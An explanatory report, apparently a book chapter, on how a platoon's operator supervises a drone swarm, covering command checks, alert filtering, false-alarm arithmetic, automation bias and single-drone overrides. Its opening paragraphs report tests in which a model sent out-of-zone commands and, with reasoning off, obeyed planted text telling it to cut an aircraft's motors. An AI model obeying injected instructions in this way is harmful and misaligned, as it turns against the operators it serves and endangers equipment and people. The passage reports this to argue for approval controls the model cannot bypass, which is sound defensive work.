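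Checks can stop a bad order if somebody has written a rule against it. In one of Ramos Silva and Burke's missions, the model was told to fly to a point 50 kilometres away, far outside the permitted zone. It declined and sent no command in 48 of 110 trials. In the other 62 it sent a command, and the server blocked it every time. When the mission was run through an older server with no boundary check, the aircraft left the zone in 9 of 30 trials. A model's refusal is a useful extra safeguard, but the platoon should not depend on it.

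Any request for confirmation also has to reach a person. In another mission, the researchers planted text telling the model to cut the aircraft's motors. The server replied with a warning and a one-time code that the model had to return to confirm the command. With its reasoning mode off, Grok 4.20 returned the code and cut the motors in all ten trials, though the aircraft was on the ground each time. With reasoning on, it refused every time. An enemy might plant instructions for the platoon's model on a sign that a drone photographs, so approval should require a button on the operator's tablet that the model cannot press.

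But approving every order would become as automatic as renewing every restriction, so it makes more sense to base the check on how serious a mistake would be. A drone can set off for the barn at once while the tablet shows the plan and a cancel button, because it is easy to call back. The swarm should wait for the operator's approval before carrying out an order that leaves an approach unwatched.

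### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is an attempt to do this for whole fleets. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's technology office in Silicon Valley, opened the $100 million challenge on 13 January 2026 with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. In the launch notice, DIU (2026) asked for software that could translate a commander's intent from "voice, text, and haptic input" (haptic means by touch) into action by machines.

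News reports describe the same contest as a search for voice-controlled drone swarms. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice controlled autonomous drone swarms* gives the same prize, launch month and organisers. "Voice-controlled" is slightly too narrow, since typed orders also count, but plain language was central from the start. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the warfare group, said in the notice that people should not have to command the vehicles by "clicking through menus or programming behaviors".

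Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes sample orders from the guidance to companies. "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" is easy to translate because it names the vehicles and a standard formation. Another order tells the vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and wait for further orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". It doesn't define a threat or specify whether the vehicles should report it, follow it, retreat or, if they carry weapons, attack. Strachan warns in *Team Players* that language models tend to fill such gaps with assumptions. It is safer to ask the operator for clarification when the order arrives, while there is still time to answer.

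Voice control is probably the hardest part of the project, according to Breaking Defense, but people talk faster than they type, and soldiers in combat want their hands on a weapon and their eyes off a screen. The company Primordial says it has tested voice-operated drones in the field with Army special operations troops.

OpenAI joined the contest as a partner of two of the selected companies. According to unnamed people in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm or handle weapons or targeting. This limits the model's role, but translation includes turning "the barn" into a set of coordinates, so an error could send an armed swarm's weapons to the wrong place even if the model has no authority over targets. Bloomberg's *Google Drops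 Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google's submission was also successful, but that the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review.

The original plan was to run increasingly difficult tests over about six months. The progress announcement of 19 November, ten months after the launch, gave no test results. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the department will publish them when the challenge is complete. The article doesn't mention voice, so it is unclear how well spoken orders work. For now, the public can judge the Orchestrator only by its requirements.

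One of those requirements is that the software must work when radio contact comes and goes, and must show operators a realistic picture of communications, "preventing false assumptions of control". Suppose the operator gives the barn order while a hill blocks the radio. The platoon's computer accepts the order and the tablet shows a tick, but drone 12 has received nothing and is still on patrol. The tablet should therefore show separately whether the computer has accepted the order, whether the drone has received it, and whether the drone is behind the barn.

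## Choosing what the operator sees

The tablet may show correctly that drone 12 is behind the barn, but the operator also needs to know what the drone has found there, and what the other 39 robots have found in the meantime. If each robot judges one scene a minute, the swarm makes 2,400 judgements an hour. Nobody could read them all, so the filter cuts them down to a few messages. It makes five kinds of decision, each of which can go wrong in its own way:

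| Decision | Example | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress | Send no alert about a branch moving in the wind | The branch was a person |
| Group | Merge four robots' reports of a truck into one alert | There were two trucks |
| Rank | List the truck above a low battery | The low battery belonged to the drone following the truck |
| Delay | Hold a report of a parked van for ten minutes | Six people got out of the van |
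| Interrupt | Sound a tone for the truck | The operator stopped watching something worse |

An operator can find a badly ranked report by scrolling down the list, and can open a grouped alert to see the four reports inside it. But a suppressed report isn't on the list, so engineers should set the five decisions separately. For example, a moving branch shouldn't trigger a tone, but it may be worth logging.

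### Approval and veto

Some messages give the operator a decision to make. At Sheridan and Verplank's level five, also called management by consent, the machine needs a person's approval to act. At level six, called management by exception, it acts unless a person vetoes the action in time.

Suppose the van drives out of the area that the standing order covers. Under management by consent, the tablet displays a request for the drone to follow, and the drone waits at the boundary for the operator's answer. Under management by exception, the tablet displays a notice that the drone will follow in 30 seconds, and the drone goes unless the operator presses "cancel".

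The choice between consent and exception matters most when the operator is busy and misses the message. The van gets away if the drone needs consent, whereas a drone that acts unless vetoed leaves its area without anyone having thought about it. The platoon's order requires consent here, but exception would suit a routine matter such as swapping a drone with a low battery for a fresh one. The filter must not hold back veto notices. If the countdown is already running and the filter delays the notice by 40 seconds, the action will have happened before the operator can veto it.

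Experiments with several aircraft have not clearly shown which approach works best. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite two studies in which people supervised up to four simulated aircraft. Management by consent worked best in one study, and the other found no difference between approaches.

In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment with four planning displays, chat messages occasionally removed a target from the list, and the operator then had to make sure nobody bombed it. Participants wrongly destroyed eight such targets, seven of them in the busier session. The group whose display fired weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed it made more of these mistakes than two of the other three groups, which Cummings and Mitchell interpret as a sign of complacency. But the group with the simplest display, who had to fire every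 weapon themselves, also made more. The groups were small and did not differ significantly, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether a veto makes people careless.

### Why nearly every alert is false

A robot's recognition software scores how much each scene resembles a threat, and the robot raises an alert when the score reaches the detection threshold. A miss is a threat that scores below the threshold, and a false alarm is a harmless scene that scores above it.

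Assume that the platoon's robots detect 95% of the threats they see and raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless scenes. That sounds good. But 1% of 2,400 scenes is 24 false alerts an hour, or 240 in a ten-hour night. If one real threat appears during the night and one robot sees it once, the expected number of real alerts is 0.95. The share of alerts that are real is therefore:

0.95 / (0.95 + 240) ≈ 0.4%

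About one alert in 250 is real. The robots classify about 99% of scenes correctly, but only one scene in 24,000 contains a threat, so even a small error rate on harmless scenes produces far more false alerts than real ones. The operator cannot change the frequency of threats among all scenes, which is called the base rate.

The obvious response is to raise the threshold. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such choices, shows what this costs. It usually assumes that the scores of harmless scenes and of threats form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres measures how well the software tells them apart:

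d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations. For the platoon's robots, d′ is 1.64 + 2.33, or about 4. Moving the threshold leaves d′ unchanged and only trades one error for the other:

| Threshold | Threats detected | False alerts an hour | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 120 | 0.08% |
| Medium | 95% | 24 | 0.4% |
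| High | 81% | 2.4 | 3% |

At the high setting, the operator gets far fewer alerts a night, but the robots miss almost one threat in five, and 97% of the alerts are still false.

Real robots may well do worse than these invented ones. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) cites research on software that looks for disaster victims in drone pictures. The software matched the best published results on test images, but in the field it missed actual victims and mistook rocks and tree limbs for people. Tree limbs could cause the same false alarms in the eastern wood.

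### Asking for a second opinion

The platoon could instead have two robots judge each scene and send an alert only if they agree. Forty robots make 20 pairs, which judge 1,200 scenes an hour. If the two robots' errors are independent, both raise a false alarm on 0.01 × 0.01, or one scene in 10,000. That is 0.12 false alerts an hour, or 1.2 a night. Both detect a real threat 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the time, so the share of alerts that are real becomes:

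0.90 / (0.90 + 1.2) ≈ 43%

This is far better than raising the threshold, because the second robot supplies new information.

The errors probably won't be independent. The two robots may run the same software, trained on the same pictures, and look at the same deer through the same fog. Suppose that when one robot raises a false alarm, its partner repeats the mistake one time in five instead of one time in 100. The pairs then raise 24 false alerts a night, and the share of alerts that are real drops from 43% to just under 4%. Pairing a camera with a microphone should help, because a deer that looks like a crouching man is unlikely to sound like one too.

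Requiring agreement also makes misses more common, because either robot can block the alert. If their errors are independent, the chance of missing the threat rises from 5% to nearly 10%. Shared errors make this increase smaller, since a partner that makes the same mistakes blocks fewer of the first robot's correct alerts. These figures apply only when the threat is in a pair's view. Twenty pairs can watch only half as many separate scenes as 40 single robots, so the threat may pass through an area that no pair is watching.

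In Barr and colleagues' simulated search-and-rescue missions, each drone has two thresholds for judging a possible victim. If the score is above the higher threshold, the drone stops and alerts the operator. The drone scans the spot again only if the score falls between the two, and the operator then receives a low-confidence alert that expires after a while. If the second scan doesn't raise the score enough, the drone disregards the detection. The operator can set different thresholds for different terrain, such as forest and desert.

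This design uses the drone's time before the operator's, which is usually the right order. The platoon could use it for the wood, provided another drone covers the patrol while the first circles something that may only be a deer. But a second scan from a new angle is not an independent check, because the same software classifies both scans. Barr and colleagues' study with human participants tested an advice system built on top of this design, so it does not show how much the two thresholds contributed.

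### What people do with unreliable alerts

An operator can respond badly both to an alarm and to the lack of one. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) uses "compliance" for how people respond when an alarm sounds and "reliance" for how they respond when it is silent. An operator who opens every alert is complying, and one who looks away from the eastern wood because no alerts have come from it is relying.

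They tested 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge for failures. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Each student completed 80 half-minute trials, and the gauge left its safe range in half of them. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were right in only 60% of trials. These are the groups' average detection scores, again measured as d′:

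| Alarm | Errors in 80 trials | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | None | 3.20 |
| No alarm | – | 3.03 |
| Prone to misses | 32 missed failures | 2.61 |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 false alarms | 2.04 |

The perfect alarm was not significantly better than no alarm, and the one prone to false alarms was clearly worse than none. Students with the false-alarm-prone version also did worse at the joystick task than those with the perfect alarm, even while their alarm was silent. They evidently kept checking the gauge because they did not trust the alarm, whether it sounded or not.

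The students confirmed 93% of the real alarms, compared with 96% in the group with the perfect alarm, but they also accepted 35% of the false ones. Most of the drop in their detection score therefore seems to have come from believing false alarms. The usual explanation for such results is the "cry wolf" effect, in which people start to ignore alarms, but that seems to have played a smaller part here.

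That mistake was reasonable, because 40 of their 72 alarms were real. The platoon's operator, with one real alert in 250, has much more reason to stop looking. Eye tracking offers some support for this cry-wolf effect. Wickens and Dixon had participants fly a simulated mission with a warning system that was 60% reliable. People whose system was prone to false alarms turned to the instruments more slowly when it sounded, while those whose system was prone to misses spent less time watching the ground.

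*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, a 2025 paper, cites several studies in which false alarms harmed performance and trust more than misses did, and one in which equally obvious errors of both kinds damaged trust about equally. It also notes that a false alarm may only delay a train, whereas a miss could endanger someone's life. The platoon is in a similar position, so it should accept many false alarms to avoid a miss, but not so many that the operator stops reading them.

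### The 70% rule and a two-hour watch

In a 2007 review of 20 studies, Wickens and Dixon estimated that people did worse with an aid than without it when the aid was less than about 70% reliable, a figure that is often cited.

This figure is easy to misapply to the platoon. The gauge experiment defined reliability as the share of all trials on which the alarm was right. The platoon's robots are 99% reliable by that measure, well above the line, but only 0.4% reliable if reliability means the share of alerts that are real. Because the answer depends on the measure, the rule is not much use for choosing a threshold when threats are this rare, and a manufacturer who advertises "99% accuracy" should have to say which measure it means.

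*Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) reports a study closer to the platoon's work. In it, 131 students supervised four simulated aircraft for two hours under a deliberately low workload. In the harder of the two main tasks, software marked the tanks it classified as hostile in each of 60 images and recommended whether to authorise a strike. The task used management by consent, and the student had 20 seconds to confirm or change each recommendation. The software was right 60% of the time for one group and 86.7% for the other.

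The students with the poorer software held their accuracy for about 45 minutes, then got worse for an hour. They recovered in the last 15 minutes, probably because they could see on the map that the mission was nearly over. The other group's accuracy dipped for about half an hour and then recovered.

On the tank task, both groups followed the software's recommendations less as time passed, although the better software was right more than six times out of seven. Wohleber et al. had expected tired people to rely on it more. They suggest that people stopped checking the advice because doing so had come to feel like an extra job. If that is correct, a filter that attaches a recommendation and an explanation to every alert could be least useful when the operator is tired and most needs help.

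The study had no group without software, so its results can't be used to test the 70% rule, and its participants were students working for course credit, who had far less at stake than soldiers. Still, the platoon's night is five times as long as the study session, and an operator whose accuracy drops after 45 minutes should not cover all of it alone. Changing operators every hour or two would be a simple precaution.

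### Trusting a good filter too much

A filter that works well brings a different problem, automation bias, which Lauren Kahn defines in her chapter of *Human, Machine, War* (Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie, 2025) as people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems. The operator may fail to look at the wood because no alert has come from it (an error of omission), or treat a farm truck as hostile because the tablet labels it that way (an error of commission).

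Experience with a reliable system makes this worse. Hussein and colleagues cite evidence that operators are less likely to notice a failure when the automation's reliability has been constant. If the filter has been right for twenty quiet nights, the operator has good reason to trust it on the twenty-first, when frost on the lenses may make it wrong.

Training the operator is only part of the answer to automation bias, which Kahn traces to the design of the system and the habits of the organisation as well as to the individual. Her examples include two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles in 2003, which began with an error in an automated decision aid and were made worse by established organisational practices. A platoon can unintentionally create the same conditions. If the platoon leader complains every time an alert caused by a deer wakes the reserve section, the operator will soon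 stop passing on doubtful alerts.

### What an interruption costs

A false alert takes time to deal with even when the operator immediately recognises it as a deer. At 30 seconds each, 24 false alerts an hour take 12 minutes, or 20% of the operator's time. With the swarm in five groups that solved most of their own problems, the operator was already busy 75% of the time, so 5% is left for everything else, including the enemy.

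The false alerts probably take up more than 20% of the operator's time. Hussein and Abbass report that people can take a long time to regain their awareness of the main task after an interruption, and that frequent switching makes them slower and more prone to error. If getting back to work takes another 30 seconds after each alert, the false alerts take up 40% of the operator's time, and the operator is overloaded before any real problem occurs.

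In Colcombe's dissertation experiments, aids with more false alarms made people worse at their other tasks. Adding a middle level of alert, so that doubtful cases are marked "possible" and stronger ones "likely", did not reduce this effect. Sounds quickly drew people's attention to the alert and away from what they were doing. A tone is therefore suitable for reporting a truck, but a very poor choice for a low battery.

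Screen layout matters too. Barr and colleagues first put drone alerts and the software's advice in separate tabs. Operators felt pressured to respond to the alerts and often missed important advice, so the researchers combined both in one list with two colours.

For the platoon, a sensible rule is to interrupt the operator only when waiting would do more harm than the interruption. A truck on the north track triggers a tone at once. A warning about a battery that will last another ten minutes can wait for a gap in the operator's work, and probable deer can go into a summary every 15 minutes.

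The filter could also adapt to how busy the operator is. *Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming*, a 2022 review, describes software that estimates workload and fatigue from body sensors, then gives the swarm more autonomy when the operator is overloaded. For the filter, an overloaded operator is better served by more grouping and longer delays for minor matters, with the threshold unchanged. The operator is likely to be busiest during an attack, which is a bad time to raise the threshold and go from detecting 95% of threats to 81%.

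### The reports nobody receives

The central difficulty with any filter is that the operator sees every false alarm, but a miss normally leaves no trace on the tablet. Better ranking or quieter tones will not solve this. At level nine of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer informs the human only if it decides to. A filter that suppresses reports works at that level, even when the operator must approve every robot movement.

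It also biases any attempt to improve the filter. Suppose the platoon adjusts the threshold each week according to the operator's complaints. The operator can complain about 240 false alerts a night, but not about a man who crossed the stream bed unreported. Since every complaint favors a higher threshold, the platoon will keep raising it, and the filter will seem to improve each week until somebody gets through.

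A filter may also leave out a danger because nobody told it to look for one. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested this with language models and 64 invented radiology cases, each combining a lump in the lung with a separate, life-threatening finding. When asked to report everything significant, the models mentioned the life-threatening finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the lump, four models mentioned that finding in only 8%, 9%, 48% and 53% of cases. When told to report only the lump, they never mentioned the other finding.

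The last result is unsurprising, since the models followed their instructions. The others are more troubling, because asking for details about one thing is an ordinary request. The effect was weaker in driving scenarios, where the dangers were more obvious. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and one flagship model in Shin's wider tests reliably kept reporting the dangers. The percentages may differ for a drone, but a platoon that tells its software to look for vehicles and people may still not be warned about smoke in the wood or a wire across the track.

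Shin's remedy was a separate, open-ended check, which restored every omitted finding in a trial of 24 cases. The platoon could run a second program that checks only whether anything in a picture looks dangerous. If this program also raised false alarms on 1% of scenes, running it on all of them would double the operator's false alerts to 48 an hour. Running it on one scene in ten would add only two or three an hour. That is reasonable for detecting smoke, which will still be there a few minutes later, but it could easily miss a person running across the track.

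### Looking behind the filter

Another remedy is to show the operator a random sample of what the filter suppressed. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations*, a 2026 paper, requires people to review such samples regularly, to keep them from approving whatever the software does. The design is for cyber operations, and the paper's central claim is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

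If the operator reviews ten suppressed scenes an hour at 10 seconds each, the review takes 100 seconds an hour, or about 3% of the operator's time. Over the night, the operator would see 100 of the nearly 24,000 suppressed scenes. If only one suppressed scene contains a threat, the chance that the sample includes it is about one in 240. If all 100 scenes are harmless, the operator can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of the suppressed scenes contain a threat, and 3% would be more than 700 scenes.

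Random sampling is therefore good at finding common faults, such as a fogged lens or a badly set threshold, but almost useless for catching a particular intruder. The platoon could improve the odds of catching one by taking half the sample from scenes that scored just below the threshold. The other half should stay random, because otherwise the operator would never see cases where the software was confidently wrong.

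A test with known answers would reveal more about misses. Before the watch begins, soldiers could walk down the track 20 times while the operator counts the alerts. If the robots report 19 of the walks, their detection rate is probably between 75% and almost 100%. That range is wide, but the test would expose a filter that detects only half of all walkers, and it would take little of the operator's attention during the night. It can't show how well the robots would detect someone who is trying to hide.

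The operator should also be able to see raw pictures on request. Looking at all 40 robots for 15 seconds each takes ten minutes, so one round an hour uses 17% of the operator's time. For comparison, *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, a 2025 review of displays for autonomous ships, describes a proposal for one person to supervise six vessels, inspecting each for about ten minutes every hour. That fills the hour, and the review warns that it may be too much for one person.

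Another weakness of raw data requests is that people make them when they are suspicious, and a suppressed report gives the operator nothing to be suspicious about. Raw pictures are most useful after an alert, when the operator can check what the neighbouring robots saw at the same moment.

The easiest remedy is to change what the map shows when there are no alerts. A blank stretch of track can mean that a robot looked and found nothing, that it looked through fog, that it has lost contact, or that no robot has been there for half an hour. If the map colours all four green, the operator will take them as safe. The map should show when a robot last had a good view of each place, and mark the place as unknown once that view is too old. Someone walking at 5 kilometres an hour covers more than 800 metres in ten minutes, so a view of the track does not stay current for long.

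Even a recent look is less reliable when visibility is poor. Suppose there is a one in 100 chance that somebody is hiding by the stream bed. If a robot that detects 95% of threats looks there and raises no alert, the chance falls to about one in 2,000. If fog has cut its detection rate to 50%, the chance falls only to about one in 200, although the tablet would show no alert in either case.

Reading such a map takes a few seconds every ten minutes, less than 1% of the operator's time. On a foggy night most of the map may turn grey, and the operator will learn to ignore it. The software should therefore point out the one or two gaps that matter most. If the status of the southern approach has been unknown for 20 minutes and no drone can see through the fog, the platoon leader can send a sentry.

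## Taking control of a single robot

At 02:40 the operator overrides the drone following the truck and brings it within 20 metres to get a closer picture. The standing order would otherwise keep the drone at least 50 metres away. The rest of the swarm continues under its existing orders.

The operator can interfere in other ways too, which differ from an override in how much they affect and in what happens afterwards:

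| Command | Example | Affects | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | "Drone 9, go to 20 metres from the truck" | One robot | The drone returns to its standing order when released |
| Veto | Cancel a move that drone 9 has announced | One proposed action | The drone carries on as before |
| Abort | "Drone 9, stop following the truck" | One task | The drone waits or flies home |
| Changed standing order | Cut the 50-metre limit to 20 metres | Every robot watching the track | The new limit applies until 06:00 |
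| Swarm command | "All drones, climb to 60 metres" | Every drone in the air | All of them need a new order to come down |

If the operator gets the closer picture by changing the limit in the standing order instead of overriding the one drone, the result at 02:40 is the same. But if the operator then forgets to change the limit back, another drone may fly within 20 metres of a farmer on a tractor at 05:30.

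An override also needs a clear scope. To approach the truck, the drone has to ignore the 50-metre limit, but it should still swerve around branches. The tablet should suspend only the rule that blocks the operator's order. It should require a separate confirmation before suspending the recharge reflex, because the platoon could lose the drone.

### Stop, Return and Nudge

Adams and colleagues describe three quick commands that the Raytheon BBN team's operators could give a single vehicle in DARPA's OFFSET exercise. Stop aborted the vehicle's current task, and the operator could then override it by assigning a new one. Return sent the vehicle back to the launch area. Nudge was a very small override that moved the vehicle a set distance (upwards, for a drone) so that it could look for a new route.

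The operators often needed these commands because drones got stuck over the launch area. The robots were at most about half a metre across, but their GPS positions could be wrong by up to 5 metres, so they had to keep well apart. When a drone couldn't find a clear route, its software marked it as blocked, and it hovered and used up battery while it searched. After 10 seconds the software cleared the mark and searched again. After three attempts it reset the whole route planner. It repeated this process until the drone had a clear route or its battery ran low.

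*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* counts the blockages in the first hour of the shift on 16 November 2021, when the team launched as many drones as it could in front of visitors. Very few blockages lasted longer than a minute. Of the 241 that lasted a minute or less, 195 ended within 30 seconds.

Operators normally waited for vehicles to free themselves, but that morning the operator intervened early to get the drones out over the town, which may have shortened some blockages. Simulations of the same plan suggest that most would have been short anyway. Without extra commands, an average of 203 simulated blockages ended within 30 seconds and only 17 lasted between 30 seconds and a minute.

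An operator who responded to every blockage would often reach the controls just as the drone freed itself. The platoon's software should therefore probably wait 30 seconds before alerting the operator to a blocked drone, unless the drone is doing something urgent, such as following the truck.

More blockages began in the minutes when more commands went out, with a correlation of about 0.45. Launches probably explain most of this correlation, because launching drones creates blockages and the simulations, which had no nudges, produced almost the same correlation. Blockages also prompt nudges, so the correlation doesn't show that the operator's interventions made congestion worse.

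The team could also prevent blockages. In simulation, drones spent less time blocked when they started 4 metres apart instead of 2, and when they took off in two waves 90 seconds apart. A platoon that needs many drones in the air quickly could do the same, so that the operator has fewer drones to rescue.

### From alert to release

The takeover at 02:40 starts with an alert, which should identify both the truck and the drone with the best view of it. The operator then has to select that drone, which can be hard when several are moving close together on a map. Pilots who tested *FleetScape*, the mixed-reality display for drone fleets, had trouble picking moving drones out of a crowded scene and had to look them up in a separate status list. A "take control" button on the alert would let the platoon's operator select the drone without searching for it.

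Next, control has to pass from the software to the operator. The standing order still applies until the tablet shows that the drone has accepted the request. An early version of FleetScape automatically zoomed in on the chosen drone, turned the map and followed the drone. That got pilots to the controls faster but made them less aware of the wider mission, so the designers switched to a gentler zoom and put a marker above the drone.

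The operator can now steer by hand or give the drone a new task, such as keeping pace with the truck at 20 metres. Giving it a task is usually better, because the operator can then study the picture instead of the controls. Specifying exact positions is slow. One OFFSET operator found it "painstaking" to place a waypoint within 2 feet of an object. The software might discard points too close together, or route the vehicle around the outside of the town.

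While the operator controls one robot, the other 39 must work with little supervision. FleetScape lets a pilot fly only one drone by hand at a time. The others continue their work, or hold position if they have a serious problem such as losing GPS. The platoon's swarm should also have another drone take over the wider view before drone 9 moves in, because at 20 metres drone 9 can see into the cab but may not see a second truck coming up behind.

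When the operator releases the drone, its old task may no longer make sense. Another drone may be following the truck, the standing order may have changed, or the battery may be too low. The software should therefore check the current order before choosing the drone's next task, and display that task to the operator. The override should also expire, because a busy operator may otherwise leave the drone hovering over an empty road. After 60 seconds without input, for example, the tablet could sound a warning and then return the drone to its standing order.

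### Twenty-seven seconds

Suppose that the truck is travelling at 15 metres a second, or 54 kilometres an hour. With some plausible invented times, taking control of the drone looks like this:

| Stage | Time | Distance the truck covers |
|---|---|---|
| Messages cross the radio link | 2 seconds | 30 metres |
| The operator notices the alert | 5 seconds | 75 metres |
| The operator understands the situation | 15 seconds | 225 metres |
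| The operator takes control | 5 seconds | 75 metres |
| Total | 27 seconds | 405 metres |

The operator needs 15 seconds to understand the situation, which is more than half of the time it takes to take control of a robot. A clearer alert that cut this to 8 seconds would save 105 metres, whereas a perfect radio link would save only 30.

A bad link makes a takeover slower. One OFFSET operator recalled a period when the vehicle positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date, and said, "We were flying blind." With a delay of 30 seconds instead of 2, the takeover would last 55 seconds, and the truck would cover 825 metres in that time.

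The closer look and the decision also take time. If the operator needs 30 seconds to bring the drone in and study the picture, and the platoon leader needs a minute to decide what to do, the whole process takes 117 seconds. The truck covers 1,755 metres in that time. If the robots detect it 2 kilometres away, the platoon has about 16 seconds to spare.

The same arithmetic shows which other threats leave room for an override:

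| Threat | Distance when detected | Speed | Time until it arrives | Time left after a 27-second takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person walking towards the platoon | 600 metres | 1.5 metres a second | 400 seconds | 373 seconds |
| Truck on the north track | 2,000 metres | 15 metres a second | 133 seconds | 106 seconds |
| Truck coming out from behind the nearer barn | 900 metres | 15 metres a second | 60 seconds | 33 seconds |
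| Attack drone heading for the platoon | 1,000 metres | 40 metres a second | 25 seconds | None |
| Interceptor heading for one of the swarm's drones | 150 metres | 30 metres a second | 5 seconds | None |

The operator has time to take a closer look at the truck behind the barn, but that would leave the platoon leader only three seconds to act on it, so the operator should probably skip the override and pass on the picture the drone already has. Against the attack drone and the interceptor, the platoon has to rely on reflexes and on decisions it made before dark.

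Taking control quickly matters less when the robot is already doing something reasonable. During the 27 seconds, drone 9 keeps following the truck from 50 metres, so the platoon lacks detail but still knows where the truck is. If the drone had wrongly gone back to its patrol, the operator might take control and see only an empty road.

### Six pilots and up to 15 drones

The platoon's operator has to switch between watching the whole swarm and handling one robot. *FleetScape* tested this kind of switching with six experienced pilots, five of them licensed in Singapore. Each wore a headset that showed a miniature city centre, where simulated drones photographed 18 building surfaces from 532 planned points. A drone that lost its GPS signal stopped and waited for the pilot to fly it somewhere with a better signal. Pilots could also send drones to different surfaces.

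Each pilot completed three seven-minute missions, one each with 5, 10 and 15 drones, in varying order. Three times in each mission, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display and asked questions. Some questions were about mission progress, such as which buildings had drones working on them. Others were about the state of the drones, such as why some had stopped and how many more would probably stop within a minute. A perfect score was 1.

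| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload, on a ten-point scale | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points photographed per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The paper identifies a limit of around 10 drones. But nearly all the loss in awareness of drone status occurred between 5 and 10 drones, so pilots with 10 had already lost track of much of what their drones were doing. Most of the professionals considered 5 drones realistic for actual flights.

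Awareness of mission progress changed less overall, but two measures of it moved in opposite directions. As the fleet grew, pilots became better at naming the buildings where drones were working (from 0.65 to 0.80) and worse at counting the buildings with finished surfaces (from 0.85 to 0.58).

With five drones, pilots took manual control more often and rearranged routes to finish smaller buildings first. With 15, they mostly left the drones to the autopilot and responded to problems. One said that with a large fleet, "my priority is to keep everyone safe". Another instead set the drones' routes before take-off because they expected chaos otherwise.

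The researchers' time estimates help explain the change. They allowed about 38 seconds for flying a drone by hand, 51 for changing a route and 5 for a take-off. Given how often they expected these tasks to arise, each drone would need about 40 seconds of attention in a seven-minute mission. Five drones would take up 47% of the pilot's time, 10 drones 94% and 15 drones 141%. If a pilot with 15 drones stopped changing routes, the figure would drop to 69%. Pilots therefore had almost no choice but to rely on the autopilot, whatever they thought of it.

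The drop in photographs per drone is harder to interpret. Fifteen drones covered about 480 of the 532 points, compared with about 380 for ten drones, so the larger fleet still did more work. It had also nearly run out of points to photograph, which may explain some of the drop.

With only six pilots, the exact scores are unreliable. Scores with 15 drones varied widely from pilot to pilot, and the difference between 0.63 and 0.61 means almost nothing. The pilots didn't repeat the missions with an ordinary screen, so the study can't show whether the headset helped. The simulation also left out radio delays, real danger and long quiet periods, and the researchers say it did not cover military missions or the tracking of moving targets. The fall from 0.86 to 0.63 is large enough to take seriously, but it doesn't prove that 5 or 10 drones is the limit for the platoon's own swarm.

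### The out-of-the-loop problem, mode errors and switching

An operator who has watched a swarm run smoothly for hours may be slow to take over when something goes wrong, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. When the program failed, people took longer to decide for themselves, and this delay was associated with poorer situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris attribute this mainly to the change from working on a problem to passively watching a machine do it. The size of these effects depended heavily on how much control people had kept.

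The 15 seconds allowed for understanding may therefore be about right at 22:00 and much too short at 04:00. If understanding takes 40 seconds, the takeover lasts 52 seconds and the truck covers 780 metres. As a simple precaution, the operator could take over one drone every half hour, look around and release it. This takes about a minute each time, keeps the operator in practice and confirms that the override works.

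A person can also understand the situation outside but be wrong about which mode the machine is in. In a mode error, someone gives a command that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another, so the machine does something unexpected. *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (Sarter and Woods, 1995) is a well-known paper on the problem. Suppose the operator brings drone 9 in to 20 metres, sees the truck stop and turns to another alert. The truck then drives off. The operator assumes the drone will follow, as it would under the standing order, but the drone is still under manual control and stays where it is.

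Confusion about which robots a command will reach is just as dangerous. In *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View* (Chen, Giannoli and Floreano, 2026), 14 people steered a simulated swarm of 15 drones through gates while looking through the camera of one drone near the back. Their commands moved all 15 drones, and the view could switch to a different drone during the flight. Participants finished 19.4% faster with leaning, hand and head movements than with an ordinary transmitter, and the study detected no difference in crashes.

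That design suits a swarm that has to fly through a gap together. The platoon's tablet could show the same kind of picture while the operator overrides one drone. If the operator means "left 30 metres" for drone 9 but the command applies to every drone in the air, all of them will move off their posts. The picture should therefore carry a label such as "controlling drone 9 only". *FleetScape* shows manual control in every view, with a yellow marker on the maps and the word "Manual" in the status list.

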